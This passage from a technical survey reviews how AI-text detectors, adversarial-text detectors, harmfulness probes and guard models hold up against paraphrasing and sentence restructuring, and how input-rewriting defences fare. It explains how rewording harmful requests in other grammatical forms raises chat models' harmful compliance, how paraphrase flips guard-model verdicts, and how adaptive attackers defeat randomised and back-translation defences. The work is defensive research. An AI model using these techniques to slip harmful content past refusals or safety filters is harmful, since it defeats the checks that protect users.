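flag the text as AI-written if  score ≤ τ
```

D measures how different two such tables are. M_AI and M_human come from reference texts. In AI text, a very surprising token is more likely to be followed by a predictable one. This pattern doesn't depend on particular words, so it could plausibly survive a paraphrase.

Chen and Khisti tested SurpMark on AI and human texts from DetectRL after both had been polished by a language model, paraphrased with DIPPER or back-translated. SurpMark caught 99.3% of the AI texts at a 5% false positive rate in all three cases, while Fast-DetectGPT caught between 42% and 85%.

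SurpMark was not scored on the same texts before paraphrasing, so the test doesn't show whether paraphrasing made it less accurate. In other tests, on unparaphrased DetectRL texts from several generators at once, it caught only 50% to 63%, but the paraphrased set may have been easier for other reasons. Chen and Khisti report detection at a threshold that flags 5% of the paraphrased human texts, whereas *Attacking Only Half the Data* set its thresholds on unaltered human texts and then counted how many paraphrased ones crossed them. A detector that does well on the first measure can still flag many human texts that have been paraphrased if its threshold was set on unaltered writing.

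### Texts written partly by AI

All these tests assume that a text has one author, a person or a machine. In November 2026, Zhao, Fu and colleagues published *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, which instead uses four classes: written by a person, lightly edited by AI, reorganised by AI, and written entirely by AI. To produce the two middle classes, they had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rework news articles, introductions to scientific papers and five-sentence stories. Light editing made small changes sentence by sentence, while reorganising could change sentence structure and style.

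They then trained a classifier on these texts and looked at how it represented paraphrases by DIPPER, this time with the reordering setting as high as the setting for changing words. Without paraphrasing, the four classes formed a fairly orderly sequence from human to AI. Paraphrasing scattered the two middle classes across much of that range, so that they overlapped with their neighbours. Texts written entirely by AI also spread out, but stayed together as a group. Restructuring therefore seems to harm detection most when the detector has to estimate how much AI was involved. In one example, an existing detector identified a story as lightly edited, but classified DIPPER's paraphrase of it as human.

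Zhao and colleagues report that classifiers trained only on unparaphrased texts are substantially less accurate on paraphrased ones. They also report that adding DIPPER's paraphrases to the training data consistently helps, including with texts by other generators.

Part of the difficulty comes from the class definitions. A paraphrased text keeps its original label, so a story that AI edited lightly still counts as lightly edited after DIPPER has rewritten every sentence. That makes sense if the label is meant to record who came up with the content, but a detector can only examine the wording, and by then a machine has produced nearly all of it.

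Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only the three classes with AI involvement, so the classifier never saw paraphrased human text in training. It could learn to treat traces of the paraphraser DIPPER as a sign of AI involvement, and would then mislabel people who had used a paraphraser on their own writing. Testing it on both paraphrased human text and paraphrased AI text would show how often that happens.

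## Do a model's internal representations reveal what the surface hides?

Before a classifier chooses a label, it turns the text into a vector of numbers, called its representation. Both the words and their order affect this vector, so a detector can check whether the vector is unusual without working out which part of the text an attacker changed. In principle, this should catch a moved phrase as easily as a swapped word. But researchers have tested the best-known detectors of this kind only on typos, word swaps and back-translation, so the case for using them on restructured text is still mostly theoretical.

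The theory comes from image classification. Ordinary texts with the same label tend to have vectors in the same region. An attack that flips a text's label pushes its vector out of that region towards another, and the vector may land where there are few ordinary texts.

### Local Intrinsic Dimensionality

Local Intrinsic Dimensionality (LID) measures how fast neighbours accumulate as one moves away from a point. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it multiplies them by four, and in a solid by eight. Let F(r) be the share of points within distance r. In d dimensions F(r) is proportional to r^d, and the definition of LID recovers d:

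```
LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r) = r · d·r^(d−1) / r^d = d
```

With real data, a detector estimates LID from the distances r_1 to r_k between a text x and its k nearest neighbours:

```
LID(x) ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) ]
```

Here is an example with three neighbours and invented distances:

| Text | Distances | ln(r_i / r_k) | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 2, 4 | −1.39, −0.69, 0 | 1.4 |
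| Altered | 3, 3.5, 4 | −0.29, −0.13, 0 | 7.1 |

The altered text has no close neighbour. Its three nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, as the members of a group are from a point well outside it. Only the ratios between the distances affect the result, so distances of 30, 35 and 40 would also give 7.1.

Liu and colleagues adapted LID from images to text. Each of BERT's 12 layers produces a vector for the first token, which BERT classifiers commonly use to represent the whole text. The detector computes LID at every layer and passes the 12 values to a logistic regression trained on labelled examples to separate clean texts from altered ones.

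### MDRE: distance to the nearest text with the same label

The same group also proposed a method of their own, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE). It uses a single nearest neighbour but four language models:

1. The victim classifier labels the incoming text.
2. MDRE picks out the training texts to which the classifier gives that same label.
3. BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART each encode the incoming text and those training texts.
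4. For each model, MDRE records the distance from the incoming text to the nearest training text.
5. A logistic regression turns the four distances into a verdict.

With F as the victim classifier and H_j as the j-th language model, the distance is:

```
d_j(x) = smallest ‖H_j(x) − H_j(t)‖  over training texts t with F(t) = F(x)
```

Suppose an attacker rewrites a negative film review so that the classifier labels it positive. MDRE compares the review's internal representation with those of other reviews the classifier labels positive. Because the rewritten review is still negative, its representation may be far from even the nearest of these, however the attacker rewrote it.

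An unaltered review that the classifier mislabels is in the same position, however. The test by Liu and colleagues doesn't show how often MDRE flags such reviews, because it included only clean texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and altered texts that the classifier had labelled wrongly. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the classifier's mistakes, whether or not an attack caused them. Mistakes on clean text aren't rare. BERT mislabelled 7% of ordinary IMDb reviews and 18% of ordinary sentence pairs in MultiNLI (called MNLI in other papers).

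### What happened on back-translated text

Liu and colleagues attacked BERT with typos, word swaps and back-translation through several languages. They chose back-translation because they knew of no other phrase-level attack that works on whole paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of texts each detector classified correctly. Half the texts were altered, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Attack | LID | MDRE | DISP | FGWS |
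|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Typos | 91.4 | 91.9 | 89.4 | not run |
| IMDb | Word swaps | 84.1 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
| IMDb | Back-translation | 90.9 | 95.1 | not run | not run |
| MultiNLI | Typos | 73.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 | not run |
| MultiNLI | Word swaps | 58.5 | 63.2 | 61.4 | 61.3 |
| MultiNLI | Back-translation | 61.5 | 68.1 | not run | not run |

LID and MDRE detected back-translation better than word swaps on both datasets. This is weak evidence about how they handle changed sentence structure, because back-translation mostly changes words, and it changes them throughout the text, which gives a detector more changes to detect. Nobody ran DISP or FGWS on the back-translations, so we can't tell whether edit-based detectors would have done worse.

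The large gap between the datasets matters more for practical use. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the MultiNLI test set, whose texts come from different sources than the training texts. A clean text of an unfamiliar kind may lie far from all the training texts, in which case the detector can't use distance to tell it from a tampered one. A company that trained such a detector on film reviews and used it on customer complaints could have the same problem.

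That may not be the whole explanation, because DISP and FGWS don't measure distance from training texts and they also lost 14 to 18 points on MultiNLI. MultiNLI texts average 34 words and IMDb reviews 262, so a detector has less evidence to use in each MultiNLI text. MultiNLI has a second test set from the same sources as its training texts, and running the detectors on it would have helped to separate the effect of text length from that of unfamiliar sources.

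Three classifiers that the attack hadn't targeted labelled 79% to 87% of the word-swapped IMDb reviews correctly, but only 30% to 33% of the back-translated ones. For a second BERT, trained the same way with a different random seed, the figures were 70% and 18%. The word swaps evidently exploited quirks of the targeted model. The back-translations lowered every classifier's accuracy much further, perhaps because many of them had changed what the review said, in which case some of the labels counted as wrong were right. Liu and colleagues relied on an automatic similarity score to check meaning. If that score let many bad translations through, MDRE's 95.1% partly measures how well it detects bad translations.

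A detector using distances computed with BART alone reached 93.3% accuracy on the back-translated IMDb reviews, slightly more than one using distances computed with BERT (91.3%), the model under attack. A defender could therefore run such a detector without access to the attacked model's internal vectors, although the detector would still need that model's labels.

### LAROUSSE: no examples of attacks

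LID and MDRE both need altered texts to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained them on 80% of the examples of an attack and tested them on the remaining 20%, so the scores apply only to attacks seen in training. LAROUSSE, which Colombo and colleagues published in 2023, needs no altered texts because it compares a text only with clean training texts.

LAROUSSE takes the vector z from the classifier's last layer and asks how deep it lies among the training texts that share its predicted label. The measure of depth is the half-space mass. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut through the space:

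```
D(z) = average share of training vectors on z's side, over many random cuts
flag x if  D(z) ≤ γ
```

To make a cut, the program draws a random direction and 32 random training vectors, and lines the vectors up along that direction. It cuts at a random point in the middle half of their range and records the share on each side. It does this 10,000 times. For a new text, it only has to find which side of each cut the text falls on and average the recorded shares. Three cuts with invented numbers show the idea:

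| Training vectors left / right | Ordinary text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 2 | left: 0.94 | right: 0.06 |
| 10 / 22 | right: 0.69 | left: 0.31 |
| 27 / 5 | left: 0.84 | right: 0.16 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.18 |

When a cut divides the group, a text in the middle usually falls on the side with more texts, while one at the edge often falls on the side with fewer.

LAROUSSE improved only modestly on an older method, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average training vector relative to the spread of the data. With thresholds set to catch 90% of attacks on RoBERTa, LAROUSSE flagged 29% of clean texts and the best version of the older method flagged 32%. For attacks on BERT, both flagged 32%. A detector based on how well GPT-2 predicts the text did far worse, flagging 56% to 58% of clean texts.

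The results behind these averages vary widely. On SST-2, LAROUSSE's false positive rate was below 10% against the strict version of TextFooler and above 70% against an attack that imitates common typing mistakes. On IMDb, a different random choice of clean reviews could change the rate by more than 30 points for some attacks. None of the attacks restructured sentences, so the best evidence that a model's vectors can separate restructured text from clean text is still the BERT classifier trained on SCPN paraphrases, which may have learned SCPN's style.

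### When grammatical form changes a refusal

A detector can also use representations to judge a text's content instead of whether someone has tampered with it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal vectors as input. If rewording a text changes the model's answer but leaves the relevant information in its vectors, a probe could still find that information.

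Refusals offer a way to test this. A chat model that declines harmful requests is in effect classifying them, so a rewording that gets past the refusal is a form of adversarial text. In *Mood Matters* (August 2026), Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related subjects, all in the same grammatical form (here called the standard form). A language model rewrote each request in seven other forms by changing its mood (such as statement or question), tense or voice, or by replacing verbs with nouns.

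Sixteen language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each answered every harmful request ten times. A model failed a request if any of the ten answers was harmful. Every model's failure rate was higher on the form it handled worst than on the standard form, by 15 to 71 percentage points. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and in three model families the gap grew with size.

Changing a request's tense or mood can slightly change its meaning, so a model may sometimes have answered a milder question. To limit this problem, Klerings and colleagues counted only answers that an automatic judge rated as both compliant and harmful. The judge agreed with human labels on 91.7% of 120 answers, and nearly all its errors were compliant, harmful answers that it missed.

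Next, they looked for harmfulness in the models' internal vectors. Their probe averages the vectors of the harmful training requests into one centre, μ_harmful, and those of the harmless requests into another, μ_harmless. A new request with vector h gets the score:

```
s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)
call the request harmful if the average of s over all layers ≥ 0
```

The probe was trained only on requests in the standard form, but its accuracy stayed near 70% on all eight forms, while refusals varied greatly across them.

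Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of harm is stable across forms. The result suggests that rewording affects the decision to refuse more than it affects the information available for that decision. But 70% is not very accurate when guessing gives 50%. The 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 refused all 100 harmful requests in the standard form and 25 of the harmless ones. Its refusals therefore separated harmful from harmless requests with 87.5% accuracy, so a 70% probe probably misses much of the information a model can use. A steady average also doesn't show that the probe gets the same requests right in every form. As a safety filter, the probe would miss too many harmful requests and flag too many harmless ones.

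### Steering the grammar signal

If the information about harm survives, something else must be changing the refusals. Klerings and colleagues searched for it in Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into a large number of separate features, many of which people can interpret. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's vectors. Let R be the strength of the signal along that direction. The effect of a feature with direction d_i is then roughly:

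```
effect on refusal = d_i · ∇R
```

The gradient ∇R shows which small change to an earlier layer would increase R most. The researchers kept features that would raise R and that also responded differently to different grammatical forms in a separate set of ordinary sentences. From these, they selected the features whose automatic descriptions concerned grammar or phrasing, and amplified each one separately by adding its direction to the model's vectors.

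The strongest feature responds to the standard form. Across the seven other forms, the model had answered 97 harmful requests, but it refused all of them when Klerings and colleagues amplified this feature. As a control, they amplified three randomly chosen features by the same amount, and the model refused 18.2% of the requests on average. Pushing the vectors in an arbitrary direction therefore causes some refusals, but far fewer.

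Refusal seems to depend on a combination of grammatical form and apparent harm. The same amplification made the model refuse only 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, even though these resembled harmful ones. Suppressing the feature stopped the model from refusing 23% of the harmful requests in the standard form, but it gave a harmful answer to only 8%.

The random control does not settle whether the effect is specific to grammar. The researchers selected the successful feature partly because it would raise the refusal signal, so it was likely to beat features chosen at random. A stricter control would have used features that raise the signal just as much but are unrelated to grammar. If those also triggered refusal every time, the experiment would be weaker evidence about grammar in particular. Similar features in two larger models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, produced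 refusals in 97% and 98% of cases, but the researchers selected them the same way.

### Repair by more varied training data

The training data are more direct evidence that grammar plays a role. Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training data of three open model families and found that 59% to 87% of the prompts, depending on the family and stage, ended with a sentence in the standard form. Training on such data puts little pressure on a model to extend its refusals to requests in other forms.

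To test this, they trained a base version of Llama 3.1 to follow instructions, with safety examples making up a small share of the training data. The safety examples all had the standard form in one run and a mixture of forms in another.

| Failure rate | Standard form only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|
| Form that was worst before the repair | 85% | 8% |
| Standard form | 0% | 23% |
| Average of all eight forms | 41% | 12% |

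The worst case fell from 85% to 23%, which is a large improvement. The introduction to *Mood Matters* gives the fall as 85% to 8%, but 8% is the new figure for the form that was originally worst. The standard form had by then become the worst, at 23%. It probably got worse because it now had fewer safety examples, while most of the ordinary instructions still used it. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed.

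### Probes that learn the sentence pattern

Other probes depend heavily on form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but between 0% and 43% on harmful requests from two unfamiliar datasets.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping the grammar. Probes for three models classified only 21% to 37% of these texts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same texts to remove the original pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Wang and colleagues didn't test harmful requests reworded to remove their usual pattern,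 but a probe that relies on the pattern could easily miss such requests.

Training data probably explains why one probe depends heavily on grammatical form and the other doesn't. Klerings and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same form and similar subjects, so form couldn't be used to tell them apart. The training sets in *False Sense of Security* came from different collections, and the harmful ones had typical phrasings. Even a simple word-counting classifier usually reached 95% on them. The 98% probe had an easier task than the 70% probe and learned a shortcut, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better.

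More varied training data helps here too. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets, holding out one at a time for testing. They cite earlier work in which such classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC on unfamiliar datasets, much less than in the collapse above. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of that collapse. David and Fomin gained up to about four more points by adding a short instruction after the user's text that asks the model to classify it. Labels of "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". None of these experiments tested rewording directly.

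### How much survives a rewording?

Probes can pick up information that word-based methods miss and still lose a lot of accuracy when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which kinds of capability a request calls for. The table shows the accuracy of this probe on Llama 3.1, for ordinary requests and for 220 requests deliberately worded to mislead.

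| Method | Ordinary wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Single words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Short word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence vectors from a separate encoder | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe lost a third of its accuracy, while the other methods lost more than half. It also beat the separate encoder, whose vectors represent the sentence as a whole, so the language model's own vectors seem to contain information that the encoder's lack.

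Training a probe on reworded text may not fully solve the problem, because rewording can damage the information the probe relies on. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's vectors separate true statements from false ones. They altered the statements with typos, negation, translation and a program that reorders clauses to imitate Yoda. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. In every model family and dataset they tried, the probes became less accurate as the text became less predictable to the language model.

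Yoda's word order is rare in English, but a good structural paraphrase sounds natural. The restructured reviews in *Hidden Killer* were even slightly more predictable than ordinary ones. If unpredictability is what weakens a probe's performance, fluent restructuring should weaken it less, which would fit the probe's steady performance in *Mood Matters*.

One experiment compares word changes and structural changes directly, but its result is hard to interpret. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on wrong answers. A probe could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On 106 reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, with almost no difference between rewording by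 synonyms, new structure or back-translation.

Zolfaghari attributes the fall to the probe's dependence on exact phrasing. But for four of the five models, the same probe scored above 0.99 on exam questions from a different collection, covering new subjects, so it can hardly depend on the exact wording of the original questions. Something else probably differed in the rewording test, such as which part of the question and answer the vectors came from. The equal scores for the three kinds of rewording therefore provide little evidence about the effect of structure.

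### Safety classifiers under paraphrase

Guard models, which check a chatbot's replies for harmful content, have a similar weakness. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model paraphrase replies and measured how often at least one paraphrase changed a guard model's verdict. Across six guard models, the verdict changed for 36% to 75% of the replies that the guard model had confidently classified as unsafe, but for fewer than 1% of those it had confidently classified as safe.

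Attackers benefit from this kind of error, in which unsafe text comes to look safe. However, the high percentages may rest on very few replies, since several are round figures such as 50% and 75%. A paraphraser may also soften offensive text. The same small model both wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the meaning, so it could have missed its own changes.

As a remedy, Pinneri and Louizos trained the guard models to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. If p_i is the score of paraphrase i and p̂ is the target for the set, training minimises:

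```
L = (1/n) · Σ_i |p_i − p̂|
```

When the target was the plain average, the models tended to call everything safe, which made them consistent but less accurate. A more cautious target, which depends on how the scores are spread, cut the average rate of changed verdicts in the larger Llama Guard from 45% to 25% and raised its accuracy on a separate safety test from 72.5% to 74.5%.

The training carried over only partly to styles it hadn't included, such as legal language and pirate talk. The larger Llama Guard changed its verdict on 37% of confidently unsafe replies, down from 58%. On confidently safe replies, the rate rose from 6% to 10%, and in the larger Granite Guardian from 19% to 27%. So the repaired models missed fewer unsafe replies but wrongly flagged more harmless ones written in unusual styles.

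### Unusual writers and informed attackers

Any detector that flags unusual representations will sometimes flag text from people who just write unusually. The results on MultiNLI suggest that this problem can be severe for texts from a new source. Probes for harmful content have the related problem of reacting to alarming words. In *False Sense of Security*, they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing such words, for instance one about "killing" a computer process.

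A second opinion can reduce these errors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. They decide the clear cases with a probe and send the uncertain ones to a language model:

```
score ≤ τ_1             →  allow
τ_1 < score < τ_2       →  ask the language model
score ≥ τ_2             →  flag
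```

Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Only requests the probe is unsure about go to the language model, so this doesn't help an unusual writer whose text the probe confidently misclassifies.

Attackers who know about the detector are harder to defend against. Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE has some protection because its score changes in jumps as a text crosses the random cuts, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. But an attacker can replace the jumps with a smooth approximation and follow its gradient instead. Liu and colleagues note that an attack of this type defeated LID on images, but leave open whether it would work on text.

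For paraphrases, an attacker may not need gradients at all. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the paraphrases that fool a classifier, and an attacker who can query both models has ten such paraphrases of one text. If the detector's misses were independent, the chance that at least one paraphrase gets through would be:

```
1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65
```

The misses will be correlated because all ten have the same meaning, so the true chance is probably lower. Limiting the number of queries would help, unless the attacker can build a copy of the detector to practise on. Google uses probes of this kind in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

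## Does rewriting the input before judging it help?

Rewriting a text first can help a classifier that judges the text's meaning, such as its topic or sentiment, but it can harm a detector that relies on the wording, because the rewriter replaces that wording. In either case, an attacker who knows about the rewriting can plan for it.

The defender runs each incoming text x through a rewriter R and then has two options:

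```
judge the rewrite:     label = F(R(x))
measure the change:    score = d(x, R(x))
```

Here F is the classifier and d is a distance between two texts, such as edit distance. Classifying a rewrite instead of the original input may defeat an attack that depends on the text's exact form. For example, a paraphraser might turn "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" into "there's no joy in seeing a child suffer". This removes the attacker's clause order, and the classifier may label the review negative again. Replacing words with synonyms wouldn't change that order, so a paraphraser seems better suited to restructured text, though published tests support this less than one might expect.

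### Four ways to rewrite a film review

Wang and colleagues, who trained the BERT detector that recognised SCPN's output, also tested four kinds of random rewriting. One of their examples is a review praising a musical from India.

- Synonym substitution replaces a quarter of the words at random. It changed "music" to "euphony".
- Adverb insertion puts a neutral adverb before a verb, which gave "exquisitely newly blends".
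- Masked-word prediction lets a language model refill part of the sentence. It moved the film to China.
- Back-translation changed "blends" to "combines" and moved the idea of "exquisitely" to the end of the sentence.

A spelling checker cleans up each text first. The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2 film reviews with two of the four methods. "Prepared" means the attacker fooled the undefended classifier and the defender then rewrote the result once. "Querying" means the attacker could test every attempt on the classifier with the rewriting in place.

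| Attack | No rewriting | Synonyms, prepared | Back-translation, prepared | Synonyms, querying | Back-translation, querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 90.5% | 91.5% | | |
| DeepWordBug | 19.8% | 68.5% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 59.6% | 76.6% | 74.5% | 36.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 35.2% | 54.1% | 68.5% | 8.5% |
| SCPN | 71.8% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 72.8% |

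One round of back-translation raised accuracy on SCPN's prepared examples from 71.8% to 81.9%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to the attack. But the other three methods did about as well, at 81.8% to 82.8%, and inserting an adverb leaves every clause where the attacker put it. So undoing SCPN's effect on the classifier often doesn't require restoring the original sentence structure.

Synonym substitution recovered 48% of the accuracy lost to SCPN and 41% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler. This is surprising because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which should make its successes easier to reverse. SCPN's garbled words may partly explain the result, since the spelling checker or a synonym can remove them.

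Rewriting the input probably can't stop some of the SCPN attacks that still succeed, because SCPN sometimes changes what a review says, and a faithful rewrite will keep the new meaning.

### When the attacker can query the defence

Back-translation lost nearly all its benefit once the attacker could query the defended classifier. Accuracy under the SCPN attack was 72.8%, only one point higher than with no defence, and back-translation did not help against TextFooler or BERT-Attack. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better under SCPN, with 80.8% accuracy.

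Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Back-translation relies on a second neural network, so an attacker can exploit that network's weaknesses as well as the classifier's. Random substitution gives a different answer each time, which interferes with programs like TextFooler that use the classifier's scores to decide which words to change first.

SCPN doesn't rank words, so the confusion matters less there. A simpler explanation may be that a translation program usually gives the same output for the same input, so a paraphrase that fools the classifier after translation once will do so again. The attacker can try several templates until one works. With random synonyms, a paraphrase that gets through once may fail the next time.

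In the table, TextFooler did worse against the random methods when it queried the defended classifier (74.5% classifier accuracy) than when it ignored the defence (59.6%), and for BERT-Attack the gap was 33 points. An attacker with a copy of the undefended classifier would therefore do better to prepare the text on that copy and submit it once. The lower accuracies are the safer estimate of how well random synonyms defend the classifier.

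Rewriting every text also loses some accuracy on clean ones. To limit this, Wang and colleagues built a combined defence that substitutes random synonyms only in texts their detector flags. They also trained the classifier on rewritten reviews. Accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews was then 92.4%, almost the same as without a defence. Across MR, SST-2 and MNLI, the combined defence recovered 64% to 78% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler, but only 35% to 48% of that lost to SCPN.

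### Attackers who plan for the rewriting

If a random defence confuses the attacker's search, the attacker can average out the randomness. For each candidate text x, the program makes several random rewrites t_i(x) and uses the mean of the classifier's scores to guide the search:

```
score(x) = (1/5) · [ F(t_1(x)) + … + F(t_5(x)) ]
```

This favours candidates that fool the classifier however the defence rewrites them. Wang and colleagues tried it with TextFooler and BERT-Attack against their combined defence. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.8% under TextFooler and from 65.1% to 59.3% under BERT-Attack. Across all four datasets, the extra loss was about 2 to 7 points.

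The same trick works much better on images, where an attacker can follow a gradient through continuous pixel values. A word-swap program has to search a finite set of synonym combinations. Wang and colleagues suspect that few of these still fool the classifier after random rewriting, and that the search runs out of queries before finding them. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) supports the point about queries. Its defence adds noise inside the classifier, and attacks that averaged over the noise did worse than ordinary ones within the usual query limit. With ten times as many queries, the averaging attacks lowered the classifier's accuracy, so part of the protection comes from the number of queries an attacker needs.

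Back-translation is easier for attackers to plan for. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, first confirmed that it works against attackers who don't expect it. Translating through Spanish, German or French undid over 66% of the examples from six attacks on letters and words. That figure is generous because it counts an example as undone if any of the three languages changed the classifier's answer, and a defender wouldn't know which language's result to trust. With a single language, about half of TextFooler's examples survived.

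They then built the translation program into the attack. Each time the attack swaps a word, it translates the candidate into the chosen languages and back, and discards it unless the result still fools the classifier, so every final example gets past those translations. This attack succeeded 60% to 75% as often as the original. When its examples were translated through a language left out of the search, 67% to 74% still fooled the classifier, compared with about 51% for plain TextFooler.

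None of these planned attacks used restructured text. The obvious way to do so would be to generate paraphrases from many templates, rewrite each a few times, and keep one whose rewrites all fool the classifier. SCPN's result against back-translation suggests that this would often work.

### Rewriters that learn to undo an attack

A rewriter can also learn what to repair. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5 to restore the original versions of texts altered by TextFooler. The training pairs for this rewriter, called ATINTER, included half-finished attacks, so that it would learn to undo each step, and clean texts paired with themselves, so that it would learn to leave unaltered text alone.

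ATINTER raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 4.8% to 24.0% on SST-2 and from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG News, and lowered accuracy on clean texts by less than half a point on both. In the same test, an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' defence reached only 19.5% on SST-2, far below the 72.3% reported for the later version. The undefended classifier also did much worse than in Wang and colleagues' test (4.8% against 36.2%), so the attack was evidently stronger. TextFooler needed only about 115 queries per review against the earlier version of the defence, so a very large number of queries doesn't explain the attack's strength.

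Gupta and colleagues didn't test ATINTER against sentence-level attacks. The altered and original texts in its training pairs have the same word order, so it had no examples of moving a phrase. It would probably return a fluent restructured review unchanged.

A general language model has no such restriction. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o paraphrase, summarise and back-translate each text, then combined the classifier's three answers by vote. On AG News, accuracy on TextFooler's examples rose from 4.7% to 79.1%, and accuracy on clean items stayed at 92%. ATINTER reached only 24.2% in the same comparison. Jiang and colleagues may have used a version trained on film reviews, which also scored only 30.8% on news in Gupta and colleagues' own test.

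These were examples of changed letters and words prepared in advance, and the attacker could not query the system with GPT-4o in place. Back-translation also looked good under that condition. The closest result for sentence structure comes from the voting method, which cut the success rate of the structural backdoor trigger on film reviews from 87% to 44%.

### Measuring how much the rewriter changes

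The second option is to keep the original and compare it with the rewrite. For detecting AI-written text, this relies on the assumption that a language model changes its own kind of writing less than a person's. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) describes rewriting as moving a text to the nearest point in the region of text a language model would write, plus a small random shift. AI text is already in that region, so it moves less. Under this description, the paper proves that the average distance between a text and its rewrite is larger for human writing.

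*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses rewriting to guess which model wrote a text. Several models rewrite the text, and the model whose rewrite has the smallest edit distance from the input is the suspected author. If every distance is above a threshold, the method labels the text human.

When an AI text's sentences have been restructured, the rewriter may move a displaced phrase back to its usual place. Edit distance counts that move as many separate edits, which may make the text look human.

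### PIFE: edit distances as clues

PIFE ("perturbation-invariant feature engineering"), from *Modeling the Attack*, is an AI-text detector that combines the comparison with a trained classifier. A normalizer N first converts the text x into a standard form x′ = N(x). PIFE then computes a list of differences:

```
v = [ cosine similarity of the sentence vectors of x and x′,
      edit distance, Jaccard overlap, BLEU, word error rate ]
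```

BLEU measures shared word sequences, and word error rate is the edit distance in words divided by the text's length. The classifier, built on ModernBERT, receives both v and the text. The table compares the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate by PIFE and by an ordinary ModernBERT classifier trained on altered examples.

| Alteration | Trained on altered text | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
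| Look-alike letters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Synonyms | 69.6% | 91.5% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Sentence reordering | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| Mixed sentence-level changes | 48.8% | 82.6% |

The gain on look-alike letters makes sense because the normalizer can put the ordinary letters back, and the edit distance then records how many it replaced. A fluent paraphrase contains nothing for it to repair. The paper describes the normalizer as a multi-stage process that neutralises common manipulations, but doesn't list the stages. If they are the usual clean-up steps, the restructured review about the suffering child comes out unchanged. The edit distance is then 0 and the Jaccard overlap is 1, as for any untouched text, so v contains no evidence of the restructuring.

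*Attacking Only Half the Data* tested its own clean-up program, which removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and collapses extra spaces. The program exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters but none of the paraphrases. The paraphrases' similarity to the originals, measured by shared three-letter sequences, was 0.504 both before and after clean-up.

It is unclear where PIFE's 34 extra points on paraphrases come from. The normalizer may do more than clean up, in which case the comparison with x′ could resemble the rewriting methods above. The paraphrases may contain stray punctuation or odd spacing that the normalizer fixes, or the two classifiers may differ in some other way. Retraining PIFE with v blanked out would help to settle this, but the paper reports no such test, so the gain can't be credited to the edit features.

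PIFE may also have learned to treat any sign of tampering as evidence of AI. The ordinary classifier's training data included altered AI texts but no altered human ones. If PIFE learned from the same data, it could flag a person's writing as AI because of typing mistakes.

All the results come from one collection of news texts, with 1,087 by people and 14,131 by 13 language models. The test set was a tenth of the collection and had about 109 human texts, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on roughly one of them. A few human texts can therefore change the results a lot. On unaltered text, another classifier in the paper, DeBERTa, caught 93.2% of AI texts at a 3% false positive rate but 73.9% at 1%, and the difference between those two rates is about two human texts. PIFE's lead isn't just an accident of the small sample, because it also caught far more of the texts with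 mixed sentence-level changes at a 5% false positive rate (91.2% against 65.4%).

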